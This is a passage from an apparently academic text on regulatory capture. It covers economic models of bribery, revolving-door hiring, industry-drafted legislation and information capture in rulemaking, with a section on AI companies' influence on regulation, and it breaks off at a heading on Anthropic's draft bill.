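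The spending figures fit the idea of a single payment less well. The median firm that started lobbying and continued spent about $74,000 at first, rising to about $200,000 over the following years. If upkeep in the worked example rose in the same proportion, from 1 to 2.7, capture would be worth 29.7, slightly less than the payment of 30, and the firm would decline to pay. Firms may spend more because experience makes each dollar more productive, in which case the expected sanction would fall too. But the data cover lobbying in general and do not show whether it worked or lowered anyone's penalties.

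Some kinds of influence cost more up front, and others cost more to maintain. A bribe needs little outlay, but the firm has to keep paying. If our firm could pay an inspector 5 a year, with no outlay, for the same protection, the arrangement would be worth 13.8 at a reversal rate of 0.1, slightly more than the 11.4 it would make by capturing the agency. If the firm doubled in size, along with its gains, sanctions and bribes, but the cost of capture stayed the same, bribery would be worth 27.6 and capture 59.7 after the outlay. This agrees with Harstad and Svensson's model, in which firms bribe in poorer economies and switch to lobbying as the economy develops.

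#### What officials have to lose

The price also depends on the officials, who may lose their jobs if someone discovers a deal. In 1974 Becker and Stigler jointly published *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, which asked how much the state must pay enforcers to keep them honest. Olken, in *Corruption Lecture*, a set of slides for a course at MIT, gives a short version of the model. An official who takes a bribe B is caught with probability q and then has to take another job at the ordinary wage. Being honest pays just as well if the official's wage exceeds the ordinary wage by

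B × (1 − q) / q.

The official needs a premium of $80,000 if the bribe is $20,000 and the chance of detection is 20 percent. If the chance of detection rises to 50 percent, a premium of $20,000 is enough.

Such wages would make these jobs very attractive, so Becker and Stigler suggested charging an entry fee equal to the premium. Officials would then earn only the ordinary wage overall but would still have a lot to lose. In principle, the state could save money by auditing almost nobody and setting an enormous premium. But Olken notes that a state that had collected large fees would be tempted to fire officials without cause and resell their jobs.

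Lasting capture makes this remedy much more expensive. A firm that wants one year of leniency would pay an official at most about 6, and with a 20 percent chance of detection, a premium of 24 is enough to deter the official from accepting. If one official could provide lasting capture, the firm would pay up to 41.4, and the state would need a premium of about 166. This calculation treats the premium as a single payment. An official who expects to collect a premium for many years has more to lose, so a smaller one would be enough.

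The evidence on wages is mixed. Olken describes a study by Di Tella and Schargrodsky of public hospitals in Buenos Aires, where the city cracked down on corrupt purchasing starting in 1996. Prices for identical supplies fell by 14.6 percent during the first nine months, when monitoring was strictest. When monitoring loosened, prices rose to 9.7 percent below their original level. Better-paid purchasing officers paid significantly lower prices only in the second period. Pay may therefore matter most when officials face some risk of detection but not a very high one. The study covers buyers of hospital supplies, who, unlike regulators, handle the money themselves.

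Blocking one kind of deal may also encourage another, so the price that matters to a firm is that of the cheapest deal still available. In Olken's experiment in Indonesia, the government told randomly chosen villages that it would certainly audit their road projects, where the usual chance was 4 percent. The share of spending that went missing fell by about 8 percentage points, but village officials gave more of the paid work to their relatives.

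#### Penalties for influence and the risk of attention

The state can raise the price of influence by punishing the payment itself. Polinsky and Shavell argue in *Corruption and Optimal Law Enforcement* that bribery weakens deterrence because a bribe is smaller than the sanction it replaces, and that raising the sanction may not make up for this. The state may do better to look for and penalize bribes, even if some continue, because the offender then pays the bribe and risks a penalty for it.

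In the investment model, higher fines deter capture only if the firm cannot influence their size. Suppose the expected sanction falls from 15 to 3 because capture cuts the chance of a fine by four-fifths. If the legislature doubles the fine, the captured firm expects to pay 6, its surplus falls to 3, and capture is worth 20.7, too little to justify an outlay of 30. If the captured agency can reduce the fine as it likes, the doubling has no effect.

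Spending on influence may also attract the attention a firm wants to avoid. *Informational Lobbying and Regulatory Enforcement* (Papadimitri and Wohlschlegel, 2024) starts from this puzzle. If lobbying lowered the chance of getting caught, guilty firms would have the most reason to lobby, so a sensible agency would investigate the firms that lobby. Lobbying would then raise the expected sanction, and firms would not spend money on it.

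In one model, lobbying can lower a firm's expected sanctions even when nobody has captured the agency, provided the lobbying gives the agency true information. A firm can pay to reveal how much it would gain from a violation and how much harm the violation would do. The agency wants the best outcome for society but has limited resources, so it may promise to investigate a firm less if nothing would deter it, if a light check is enough to deter it, or if its violation would do little harm. The agency then investigates the remaining firms harder. The model requires the agency to commit to its strategy in advance and firms to reveal the truth, and a firm that expects to cause serious harm has no reason to reveal it.

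Papadimitri and Wohlschlegel also allow for an agency mistakenly finding evidence against a firm that has complied. These mistakes give even law-abiding firms a reason to want influence, because compliance then earns less than the 0 assumed in the investment model. Suppose an innocent firm faces a fifth of the normal expected sanction, or 3 a year. It still complies, since violating would cost it 5 a year on average, but capture now improves its position by 9 a year instead of 6, and the value of capture rises from 41.4 to 62.1.

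### Why influence lasts

Capture is worth much more when it is less likely to be reversed. In the worked example, halving the reversal rate from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the value of capture from 25 to 41.4. Firms may therefore look for forms of influence that are hard to undo. Landes and Posner, in *The Independent Judiciary in an Interest-Group Perspective*, argued that independent courts help interest groups for this reason. A judge who does not answer to the current legislature will enforce a law as the earlier legislature wrote it, so a favor written into law lasts after the politicians who granted it have left office. Boudreaux and Pritchard (1994), in *Reassessing the role of the independent judiciary in enforcing interest-group bargains*, consider this popular theory seriously deficient as an explanation of why independent courts exist, because it ignores how hard it is for legislators and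 judges to cooperate to maintain judicial independence. Even if they are right about why such courts exist, durable laws could still be worth more to an industry.

Corruption inside an agency can also sustain itself. Olken varies the Becker and Stigler model by letting the chance of detection fall as more officials become corrupt, for instance because fewer honest colleagues remain to report a bribe. If a fraction c of officials is corrupt, the chance of detection is 1 − c, and an official gains by taking a bribe B when the wage premium is less than B × c / (1 − c). With a premium of twice the bribe, officials gain by taking bribes only when more than two-thirds of them are corrupt, so corruption grows above that share and shrinks below it. Olken concludes that a temporary crackdown can have permanent effects. By the same reasoning, a temporary surge of bribery can corrupt an agency permanently,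 and a reform that leaves more than two-thirds of the officials corrupt in this example will not last.

Influence may persist even if every official is replaceable, because it changes the firm. In *Policy Persistence* (1995 working paper; published in the *American Economic Review* in 1999), Coate and Morris argue that governments keep policies that have outlived their purpose because firms adapt to them in ways that are expensive to undo, and then have more to lose if the policies end. The usual explanation, that beneficiaries organize to defend such policies, seems incomplete to them, because a group strong enough to keep a subsidy should have been strong enough to obtain it in the first place.

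The model has one firm, two periods and two sectors. Suppose the firm earns $10 million a year in the export sector. In the second sector, it earns $15 million with a tariff and $5 million without one. Moving between sectors costs $2 million, and the tariff costs citizens $11 million a year if the firm is in the protected sector. The politician in office values a dollar of contributions as much as a dollar of national wealth.

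If the firm is still exporting at the start of the second year, a tariff is worth $3 million to it, which is the extra $5 million in profit minus the cost of moving. The tariff would cost the country $8 million, so the politician wants at least that much in contributions, more than the firm will pay. If the firm has already moved, losing the tariff would cost it $7 million, because it would have to move back and earn less. Keeping the tariff would now cost the country only $4 million, since ending it would also waste money on a move. The firm pays the $4 million and keeps the tariff. In this example, the tariff exists in the second year only if it existed in the first.

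A firm that relies on weak enforcement adapts in a similar way. It may let its safety staff go or build plants that could not pass an inspection. Suppose returning to compliance would cost our firm 10. In the formula, this cost works like a look-back penalty because the firm pays it only after a reversal. It lowers the value of capture in advance from 41.4 to 34.8, but once the firm has captured the regulator, it would lose 44.8 in a reversal. The firm therefore has reason to spend more on upkeep as it adapts, which could lower the reversal rate that is fixed in the simple model.

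The model of Coate and Morris also explains why a temporary exemption can leave the public worse off. Suppose the tariff brings citizens $15 million in benefits in its first year, perhaps by helping a new industry get started, and costs them $11 million. A tariff lasting one year would leave them $4 million better off. But they would pay another $11 million in the second year with no benefit, and end up $7 million worse off. Voters who understood this would oppose the tariff from the start.

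Two of the model's assumptions make the policy more likely to persist. The first is that only the firm can lobby, because each citizen loses too little to organize. If citizens could make offers too, they would outbid the firm whenever they lost more from a policy than the firm gained. The second is that voters, after seeing the policy introduced, do not choose a politician who is harder to influence. Coate and Morris acknowledge that such a choice might undo their result.

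## Jobs for former regulators

Instead of paying an official who is still in office, a firm can wait until the official leaves and pay them a salary. The movement of people between a regulator and the firms it regulates is usually called the revolving door, and most of it is legal. Duchin and Wang (2024), in *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, traced the careers of the people who headed 50 US federal agencies between 2000 and 2022 and found that 64 percent moved to the private sector after stepping down.

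The prospect of a job in the industry can lower a firm's expected sanction even if nobody mentions it or asks for leniency. Suppose an inspector knows that several former colleagues now run safety departments at construction firms for twice the pay. The inspector finds an unshored trench and could defensibly call the violation either serious or willful. The maximum fine for a willful violation is almost $149,000 higher. Calling it willful would annoy people who may soon consider the inspector for a job, so the inspector calls it serious.

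### Why the firm keeps an unspoken promise

By the time the inspector applies for the job, the firm has already received the favor, but a patient firm will still pay to keep the trust of later officials. De Chiara and Schwarz model this with a firm and a long series of experts. In each period, the firm brings a new product to the agency, and a policymaker allows it unless that period's expert reports evidence of danger. Experts can hide evidence, at some harm to themselves, but they can't forge it.

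This example uses the values behind De Chiara and Schwarz's graphs, read as millions of dollars. Each product earns the firm $20 million, and half of all products are dangerous and do $30 million of harm. An expert who finds evidence of danger can hide it one time in five, at a personal cost of $0.5 million. To make hiding it worthwhile, the firm has to pay experts who reported nothing at least $0.5 million more than they could earn elsewhere. It cannot tie the offer to what an expert saw, so it pays this premium to 60 percent of all experts, although only 10 percent hid evidence. On average, the premiums cost the firm $0.3 million per product, and the extra authorizations bring in $2 million.

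The firm would save $0.5 million by breaking its promise to one expert. But later experts would see that leniency had gone unrewarded and would report everything they found, which would cost the firm $1.7 million on each later product. Breaking the promise is profitable only if the firm's discount factor from one product to the next is below about 0.23. A firm with a yearly factor of 0.9 that seeks approval every year is far above that. If it sought approval only once every 15 years, its factor between products would be about 0.21, and no expert would have reason to trust it. The premiums are the upkeep, m, in the investment formula, and they are small compared with what they protect.

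The same arrangement fails with bribes. A bribe is secret, so later experts cannot tell whether the firm paid it. The firm would gain no reputation by paying, so it would not pay, and an expert who understood this would not hide anything. Experts could in principle tell each other whether the firm had paid, but in a 2023 revision of the paper, De Chiara and Schwarz show that this works only if the experts lose nothing by passing on the message. Even a small risk of a leak would stop them.

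A job is also easier to defend than a bribe, because the firm can tell a court that it wanted the expert's skills. Protecting whistleblowers does little good when there is no agreement to report. But an explicit deal leaves evidence. Emery and Faccio's *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* cites Darleen Druyun, a senior US Air Force official who pleaded guilty to a corruption felony and was sentenced to nine months. She had inflated the price of a fleet of aircraft in a contract with Boeing, her future employer.

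Jobs and bribes are substitutes in the model. If a firm can easily ensure that a bribery deal is honored, it uses bribes, and its promises of jobs stop being credible because it could break its promise to one expert and still bribe the next. A policy that blocks one may therefore push firms toward the other.

### Banning only the experts who reported nothing

One remedy is the kind of reward for reporting that Laffont and Tirole proposed, which must be worth more to the expert than the firm's offer. With a discount factor of 0.9 between products, the firm in the example could credibly offer up to $2.8 million more than an expert could get elsewhere, so the policymaker would have to pay about $2.3 million for each report of danger. A blanket ban on jobs in the industry also prevents capture, but firms lose employees who understand the regulations.

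De Chiara and Schwarz propose a conditional ban, which stops the firm from hiring only those experts who reported nothing against it. Experts can then no longer get a job at the firm by hiding evidence, but they can still join it if they report evidence. The table gives the average benefit to society per product, counting the firm's profit, the harm done and the value of a former expert's know-how to the firm. The figures assume that each dollar of bonus costs society another dollar through taxes and political resentment.

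| Policy | Know-how worth $1 million | Know-how worth $3 million |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerate capture | $9.95 million | $11.95 million |
| Pay a bonus for reports of danger | $9.84 million | $11.84 million |
| Ban all former experts | $10.00 million | $10.00 million |
| Ban only those who reported nothing | $10.50 million | $11.50 million |

The conditional ban is always better than the blanket ban, because half of the experts find danger and can still join the firm. It is better than tolerating capture only while the know-how is worth less than $2.1 million. Above that, tolerating capture is better in the model. This result depends on counting everything a former official does for the firm as a gain to society. But the firm may hire former officials partly for their skill at avoiding enforcement, which benefits the firm at the public's expense. De Chiara and Schwarz also note that a captured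 agency may send the regulated firm people who would be more useful elsewhere. Both points strengthen the case for a ban.

If finding evidence takes effort, the conditional ban has the further advantage of giving experts a reason to look for it. But it can misfire in several ways:

- A firm that controls how safe its products are may spend less on safety, because it can hire an expert only after the expert has found a danger. This is most likely when the expert is especially valuable to that firm and safety is expensive.
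- An official who is able to forge evidence could threaten a firm with it, so the ban is safe only where someone else can check the evidence. Patent applicants and drug companies, for example, can appeal a rejection.
- Firms could take turns hiring each other's experts, or pay them through law firms and consultancies, unless the ban covers the whole industry.
- Some decisions are not clearly for or against a firm. De Chiara and Schwarz mention that it may be hard to tell whether a fine is actually harsh, and think a blanket ban could be the only effective tool in such cases.

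The last problem limits conditional bans most when regulators set penalties. These bans suit yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a drug, much better than a choice between a moderate fine and a large one. The United States already has a ban of this kind for procurement officials, who temporarily cannot take pay from a contractor after awarding it a contract above a certain size. De Chiara and Schwarz suggest extending the idea to patent examiners, perhaps only when a patent they granted turns out to be of little importance.

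### Officials who favor their later employers

The most detailed evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Patent examiners do not punish anyone, but like inspectors, they make decisions alone, with wide discretion and little supervision, and could earn more working for the other side. In 2024 an examiner with about two years at the office typically earned between $75,000 and $104,000, while a patent attorney could start at as much as $160,000. Most examiners who leave for such work join the law firms that file applications for inventors.

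In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked about a million patent applications, decided between 2001 and 2015, to the examiners who handled them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. The patent office assigns applications within each technical unit more or less at random, so examiners could not choose easy cases from firms they liked. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to the firms that later hired them, a gap of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. The office granted 63 percent of applications overall.

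An examiner who admired a firm's work might both approve more of its applications and want to work there, without trying to earn a job. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore looked for patterns that admiration would not produce. The gap averaged 16 points in years of strong job growth, but 7.4 points in years when private employers were adding few jobs. Examiners were also more generous to firms that never hired them but had offices in the same ZIP code as the firm that did, by about 5 points in the strictest comparison. They seem to have been lenient toward firms in places where they might want to work, without knowing which firm would have an opening.

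Examiners who later left also granted more patents to firms near their old colleges, the area where many of them eventually took jobs. Examiners who stayed at the patent office did not favor firms near their old colleges, so fond memories of a place are a poor explanation. Kimberly Cornaggia, a finance professor, offers that innocent explanation for this kind of pattern in an overview of the research by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. She and her colleagues found that analysts who had moved away from their home state gave its municipal bonds better ratings, which she attributes to people remembering a place fondly after they leave it.

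The leniency lowered patent quality. Patents that examiners granted to their later employers received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from other patents, a common measure of an invention's importance. These patents were also broader. Examiners usually make applicants narrow their broadest claim by adding qualifying words, about 65 on average, but they required 11.5 to 13.9 fewer words from firms that later hired them.

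Similar favoritism appears at credit-rating agencies, private companies that grade the safety of debt. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, compared analysts' ratings with those of other agencies. Analysts who were about to change jobs inflated the ratings of their future employers, but not of the other firms they rated. The inflation was small, about a fifth of one step on the rating scale. Among US state insurance commissioners, 38 percent went into the insurance industry between 2000 and 2018. According to a study by Tenekedjieva, cited by Emery and Faccio, these commissioners had been more lenient in their financial oversight before they left.

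### Officials whom firms hire for being tough

Another explanation of the revolving door predicts stricter enforcement instead. Firms need people who understand complicated rules and can win difficult cases, and an official who wants a job at one can show this skill by bringing strong cases.

*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) studied lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. It followed 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases of false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent of them left for private law firms. The study measured how hard a lawyer had pushed by the damages collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the lawyer charged the company's chief executive.

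As a group, the lawyers who left the SEC collected larger damages than their colleagues in cases that involved damages, but did not differ on the other measures. The differences were clearer for lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile in this specialty, rather than the median firm, was associated with 28 percent higher damages, a 6.8 percent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 percent higher likelihood that the chief executive was a defendant. The researchers also found some signs of weaker enforcement, on some measures, among such lawyers who were based in Washington or joined firms with many former SEC staff.

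These results cover only penalty size and the choice of defendants in cases the SEC took to court. The SEC does not publish the names of those it investigated but did not charge, so the data would miss a lawyer who did a firm the largest possible favor by dropping its case. To address this, deHaan and colleagues looked at cases with heavy press coverage, which would be hard for a lawyer to drop, and found no extra leniency in them, but this is only indirect evidence about cases the SEC never brought.

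Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, measured performance more directly, using 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's and the 24,406 ratings they gave between 2000 and 2009 to securities built from pools of loans. Another team at Moody's later corrected the ratings, and Kempf used the size of the corrections to measure each analyst's accuracy. Analysts one standard deviation more accurate than their peers were 78 percent more likely to get a job at a prestigious investment bank that sold such securities. The prospect of such a job also seems to have made analysts work harder. When an analyst's chance of being hired rose by one standard deviation for reasons unrelated to the analyst's own work, accuracy improved by 38 to 44 percent.

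Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, studied bank regulators using the online career histories of more than 35,000 people. In US states and periods with intense enforcement, more people left the agencies for private jobs, and even more joined the agencies. If banks were rewarding leniency with jobs, departures should have risen when enforcement was weak. Lucca and colleagues suggest instead that people learn skills at a regulator that are worth more to banks when enforcement is strict. But state-level data cannot show whether a particular examiner was lenient with a particular bank.

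Studies from the 2020s cover many more agencies. Emery and Faccio examined 1.9 million people in senior corporate positions and 258 US agencies from 2002 to 2018. About one in three publicly traded firms had a former agency employee in a top position. When someone joined a firm within three years of leaving an agency that imposes fines, the agency tended to impose unusually many fines around the time of the move. Duchin and Wang found that agencies brought 53 percent more enforcement actions under heads who moved between government and business than under other heads. Rules issued under the heads who moved were also more complex, which would make their inside knowledge more valuable later.

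Hiring a tough official away from an agency can weaken enforcement even if the official never did the company a favor. Amit Seru, one of the researchers who studied bank regulators, told Chicago Booth that banks might be hiring away the most capable ones to weaken oversight, though he added that companies also want good people. An agency that keeps losing its best investigators will catch fewer violations. None of these studies measures this effect.

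### How an official can be both

Leniency in return for a job explains the extra patents for later employers, the inflated ratings of future employers and the larger gap when firms are hiring. Advertising one's skill explains the larger damages at the SEC, the accurate analysts at Moody's and the busier agency heads. Most of the evidence for leniency compares an official's treatment of one possible employer with the same official's treatment of everyone else, while most of the evidence for toughness compares officials with their colleagues or agencies with each other. An official can do both by being strict in general and making an exception for a firm that might offer a job.

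Two of the studies found that the same people could be careful in general but lenient toward possible employers. Patents granted by examiners who later left for law firms received 6 to 9 percent more citations than those granted by their colleagues, except when the patents went to future or prospective employers. In Kempf's study, accurate analysts were generally not hired for optimism, but an analyst who was optimistic about a particular bank's securities was more likely to get a job there. She found few cases of analysts rating their future employers and thinks the gain in accuracy may outweigh the favoritism. The balance could be worse in law enforcement, because a few favors to the largest violators might matter more than strictness toward everyone else.

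Emery and Faccio found no general sign of favors before officials moved to firms, but they did find signs of favors before moves that followed presidential elections, when many senior appointees expect to lose their jobs. Fines were unusually rare before those moves, and government contracts were unusually common. Emery and Faccio acknowledge that many of the former officials in their sample may have had too little power to do anyone a favor, which would make favors hard to detect in the full data.

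Demand for SEC lawyers' skills may come mostly from law firms that defend companies. If toughness were simply a sign of ability, firms that sue companies on behalf of shareholders should want SEC lawyers just as much. An article in ProMarket reports that none of the lawyers its author identified in the SEC's enforcement division in 2015 had left for traditional work on the shareholders' side. Differences in pay may explain this. But an SEC lawyer whose likely employers all defend companies has a reason not to offend them, even if they admire a well-run case.

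### What cooling-off periods do

Governments delay these jobs more often than they ban them. A cooling-off period bars former officials from certain work for a fixed time, usually a year in the United States. According to Chicago Booth's overview from around 2017, stricter federal rules bar some former employees for life from representing a private party in a matter they handled for the government, but most employees can take private jobs freely.

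These rules leave much unrestricted. *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*, published by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, describes a former head of SEC enforcement who was barred for one year from appearing before the agency on behalf of his new firm's clients. During that year, he could still advise the firm and its clients behind the scenes.

In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, a short delay does little by itself. It only makes the job less valuable to the expert, and the firm is as willing to keep its promise after the wait as before. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, a one-year wait reduces the job's value by a tenth, while the firm in the example can promise more than five times the premium it needs. The delay is useful mainly because it reduces the bonus the policymaker must pay for honest reports. It works best if it applies only to experts who reported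 nothing, and the right length differs between industries. A badly chosen delay can leave the firm, the experts and the public worse off.

The limited evidence on restricting regulators' later employment points toward stricter enforcement. Duchin and Wang report that Kalmenovitz and colleagues (2022) found that SEC lawyers filed more enforcement actions after they became subject to tighter rules on later jobs. Tenekedjieva found that insurance commissioners were stricter in states whose laws limited their moves into the industry. The SEC result could fit with that of deHaan and colleagues if lawyers who hoped to leave pressed hard in the cases they brought but brought fewer of them. That would lower the probability of punishment without lowering the penalties that researchers can see. This explanation is a guess, because researchers can't tell from a count of cases how serious they were.

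The drawbacks of restrictions are harder to measure. Kempf's estimates imply that a broad ban could remove a strong incentive to do careful work, and she suggests barring analysts only from firms they have recently rated. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that their results do not by themselves justify cooling-off periods, since some talented people may never join an agency that limits their later careers. deHaan and colleagues note that the SEC might have to pay higher salaries if it restricted later jobs. A narrow ban deters fewer talented people but leaves some incentives for leniency in place. Patent examiners gave at least half as much extra leniency to other firms near their later employer as to the employer itself, and a rule that covered only the firms whose cases an official had handled would still let the official work for another firm nearby.

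## Rules written by the firms they govern

An inspector who hopes for a job can classify a willful violation as merely serious, but a stricter successor may still notice the violation. If the firm helps write the rule, it can make the same conduct legal. A well-known American case involves swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange payments tied to something such as an interest rate. After the financial crisis of 2008, Congress required banks to move some swaps trading out of the units that federal deposit insurance protects. In May 2013 the New York Times reported on a House bill that would exempt most swaps. Citigroup's recommendations accounted for more than 70 of the bill's 85 lines, and lawmakers had copied two key paragraphs almost word for word. The House passed the bill that October, and Congress put a similar exemption into a spending law in December 2014.

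The copied text is unusually good evidence that an industry wanted a change and helped bring it about, which Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires. It does not show that the change harmed the public. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, had doubted that the original requirement made banks safer.

### Why officials accept a firm's draft

Writing a rule takes knowledge that the regulated firms have and the regulator often lacks. Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that agencies turn to industry experts for guidance on new technologies partly because they lack the expertise and resources to regulate these technologies fully. A congressional office has even less of both, since a few staff members cover every subject, while a bank can assign several lawyers to one clause for a month. The office can introduce the bank's finished text at once, but its staff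 don't have time to write a better one.

Firms also gain from arguing about details. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. A former congressional staffer said companies like to fight over technical points because they know more about them, and compared this to debating the military using the military's own statistics. Another interviewee said some government posts have no public funding, so outsiders, including companies, can pay for them.

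Accepting this help can still be sensible. The same staffer recalled a hearing where a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on cybercrime to testify. Their testimony mixed useful information with points that served the company, and an office without its own experts would have trouble telling the two apart.

### How wording lowers a penalty

The trench firm from the earlier examples complies because its expected sanction of $16,551 a year exceeds the $5,000 cost of shoring. Four kinds of clause could lead it to stop complying. The probabilities here are invented for illustration.

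- An exemption takes some conduct out of the rule. If the standard stops covering trenches that stay open for less than a day, and the firm digs only those, its expected sanction is zero.
- A safe harbour treats a firm as compliant if it does something simpler, such as keeping a written safety plan. If the plan protects the firm in three cases out of four, the expected sanction falls to $4,138.
- A higher burden of proof makes the agency show more before it can punish. Suppose the agency now has to prove that a manager knew the walls were likely to collapse, and can do so in one case out of five. The expected sanction falls to $3,310.
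- A vague duty, such as a duty to shore trenches "where reasonable", gives the firm an excuse. It can say that it judged shoring unreasonable, so the agency can rarely show that a violation was willful. At the maximum fine for a serious violation, the expected sanction is $1,655.

Any of these clauses may be justified. Safe harbours make clear what firms have to do, and a high burden of proof protects the innocent, so it is hard to tell from the text alone whether a clause serves the public or only the firm that suggested it.

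A favorable clause also protects a firm better than a friendly inspector. If a captured agency ignores violations, a later agency may impose a look-back penalty for them. A firm that relied on an exemption broke no rule, so a later agency usually has nothing to punish. The clause also needs little upkeep, because inspectors and courts apply it no matter who holds office. In the investment model, capture with a 10 percent yearly chance of reversal and no look-back penalty is worth 41.4 with upkeep and 48.3 without it.

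### Comments on proposed rules

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a US federal agency must generally publish a proposed rule, invite written comments from anyone, and consider them before issuing the final rule. Lawyers call this notice-and-comment rulemaking. A court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection, so agencies have to deal with the comments they receive.

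In a 2010 article in the *Duke Law Journal*, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued that the openness of rulemaking can lead to "information capture", in which regulated firms gain control over a rule through the volume and technical complexity of the information they submit. Nothing limits how much they can send, and a firm that leaves out an argument may lose the chance to raise it in court, so firms have good reason to send too much. Other parties drop out because they cannot keep up with the reading.

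Suppose an industry has sent an agency 10,000 pages by the time the agency proposes a rule, and an expert needs three minutes to read each page. Reading them all takes 500 hours, or more than 12 weeks of full-time work. Ten companies can divide the pages among their staff, but an advocacy group with one expert cannot finish within a 60-day comment period, so it comments on a small part of the rule or not at all. This can happen without anyone lying or offering favors. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a firm profits when the agency hides information from Congress, but here firms profit by supplying more information than others can use.

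Researchers disagree about how much public comments influence federal rules. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules. Agencies tended to change final rules as business commenters wanted, but not as other commenters wanted. Business had more influence when it supplied a larger share of the comments. This pattern could result from capture, but it could also arise because business comments were better informed.

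Other studies, however, have found less evidence of influence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) notes that early studies found little sign of disproportionate business influence, and that recent computational studies have found at best weak links between what commenters request and what final rules contain. It also describes Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When agencies cited a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. They often cited comments that they rejected, particularly from well-funded groups, apparently to build a record that would survive in court. Even a rejected comment takes up the agency's time, though, and delaying a rule is often worth money to a firm that dislikes it.

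Comments may also come too late to show the industry's influence. If an agency has talked to the industry before it publishes a proposal, the proposal may already contain what the industry wanted. The final rule then differs little from the proposal, and a study that counts changes finds no influence.

*Lobbying with Lawyers* (Libgober and Carpenter, 2018) compared movements in banks' share prices within the day around the Federal Reserve's announcements of rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US law passed in response to the 2008 crisis. Banks that had commented on the rules ranked on average between the 55th and 62nd percentiles of all banks, compared with the 50th expected if commenting made no difference. Across all the rules, this advantage was worth $7 billion to shareholders of the publicly traded banks that had taken part.

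Banks that choose to comment may differ from the rest, for instance by having better lawyers who would help them adapt to any rule. To address this, Libgober and Carpenter closely examined two rules, one on banks' trading for their own profit (the Volcker Rule) and one on the fees that banks charge shops for debit-card payments. They concluded that the gains came from changes that comments had brought about. The $7 billion measures shareholders' gains, not the public's losses. But writing comments takes only lawyers' time, so the comments were an excellent investment even if they produced only a small part of that gain.

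### AI companies and the evidence on capture

Information capture is likely to be a particular danger in AI regulation, because developers know far more about their systems than officials do. Tran and colleagues looked for signs of it in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, leaving out duplicates and very short comments. They identified the sources each comment cited and controlled for comment length.

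A company's public comment of typical length cited about four sources, while one from a university or a civil society group cited more than nine. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as companies, which relied mostly on websites. Tran and colleagues found "little support" for the idea that public comments alone are a means to information capture.

This is good evidence about what companies cite, but it tests only part of Wagner's argument. She was concerned with total volume, which a comparison at equal length removes. The study also left out supplementary attachments, where a company trying to overwhelm an agency might put most of its material. Counting citations may also understate how much companies contribute, because a developer's unpublished test results do not count as a source, though they may be just what a regulator needs. In a survey that Tran and colleagues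 cite, 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

Some of the industry's evidence also comes through trade associations, which often represent the same companies. These associations cited legal sources at more than three times the companies' rate. Thirty-eight organizations, 10 of them businesses, accounted for 55 percent of commenters' citations of their own work. If only a few organizations pose a risk of information capture, a comparison of whole sectors would miss them. Many of the 40 proposals have not led to a rule, so the study cannot show whether the comments changed anything.

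The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed were more worried about other kinds of influence. Agenda-setting, which means influencing the problems officials discuss and the solutions they consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and direct advocacy in 13. Nine mentioned information management, mostly companies withholding information. OpenAI, for example, disclosed much less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Only one interviewee mentioned information overload, Wagner's main concern. AI companies seemed to gain more by withholding information than by overwhelming officials with it.

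A company can get the rules it wants through agenda-setting, without anyone copying its text. AI companies have published voluntary safety policies, and interviewees worried that these would become the starting point for regulation. A company can easily comply with a law modeled on its existing practice. The former congressional staffer thought that some large companies want such laws so that their competitors have to meet the same standard.

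Most of the experts interviewed feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. They mentioned companies' attempts to weaken the European Union's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising the computing power threshold above which a model counts as advanced. Either change would exempt some models from the strictest rules. Even so, most did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured.

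The interviews took place before most governments had AI rules to enforce, and the sample excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewers showed each person a list of possible kinds of influence. The counts therefore reflect which kinds these experts recognized and considered important in early 2024, and are weak evidence of how much each kind changed policy.

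In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 patterns of corporate capture and searched for them in 100 news articles. The articles covered the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France, all held between 2023 and 2025. The researchers found 249 instances. The most common kinds were narratives against regulation, such as the claim that it stifles innovation, and what they call elusion of law, meaning violations or disputed readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labor law.

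Coding news articles in this way can show which tactics companies use in public and how often journalists write about them. It cannot measure private meetings or show that a tactic changed a decision. The total depends on which articles the researchers chose and how finely they divided the patterns. The count is also a poor measure of capture because it includes claims that regulation stifles innovation, which may be true, and breaches of copyright law, which do not necessarily mean that a company has influenced anyone who enforces it.

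### Anthropic's draft bill

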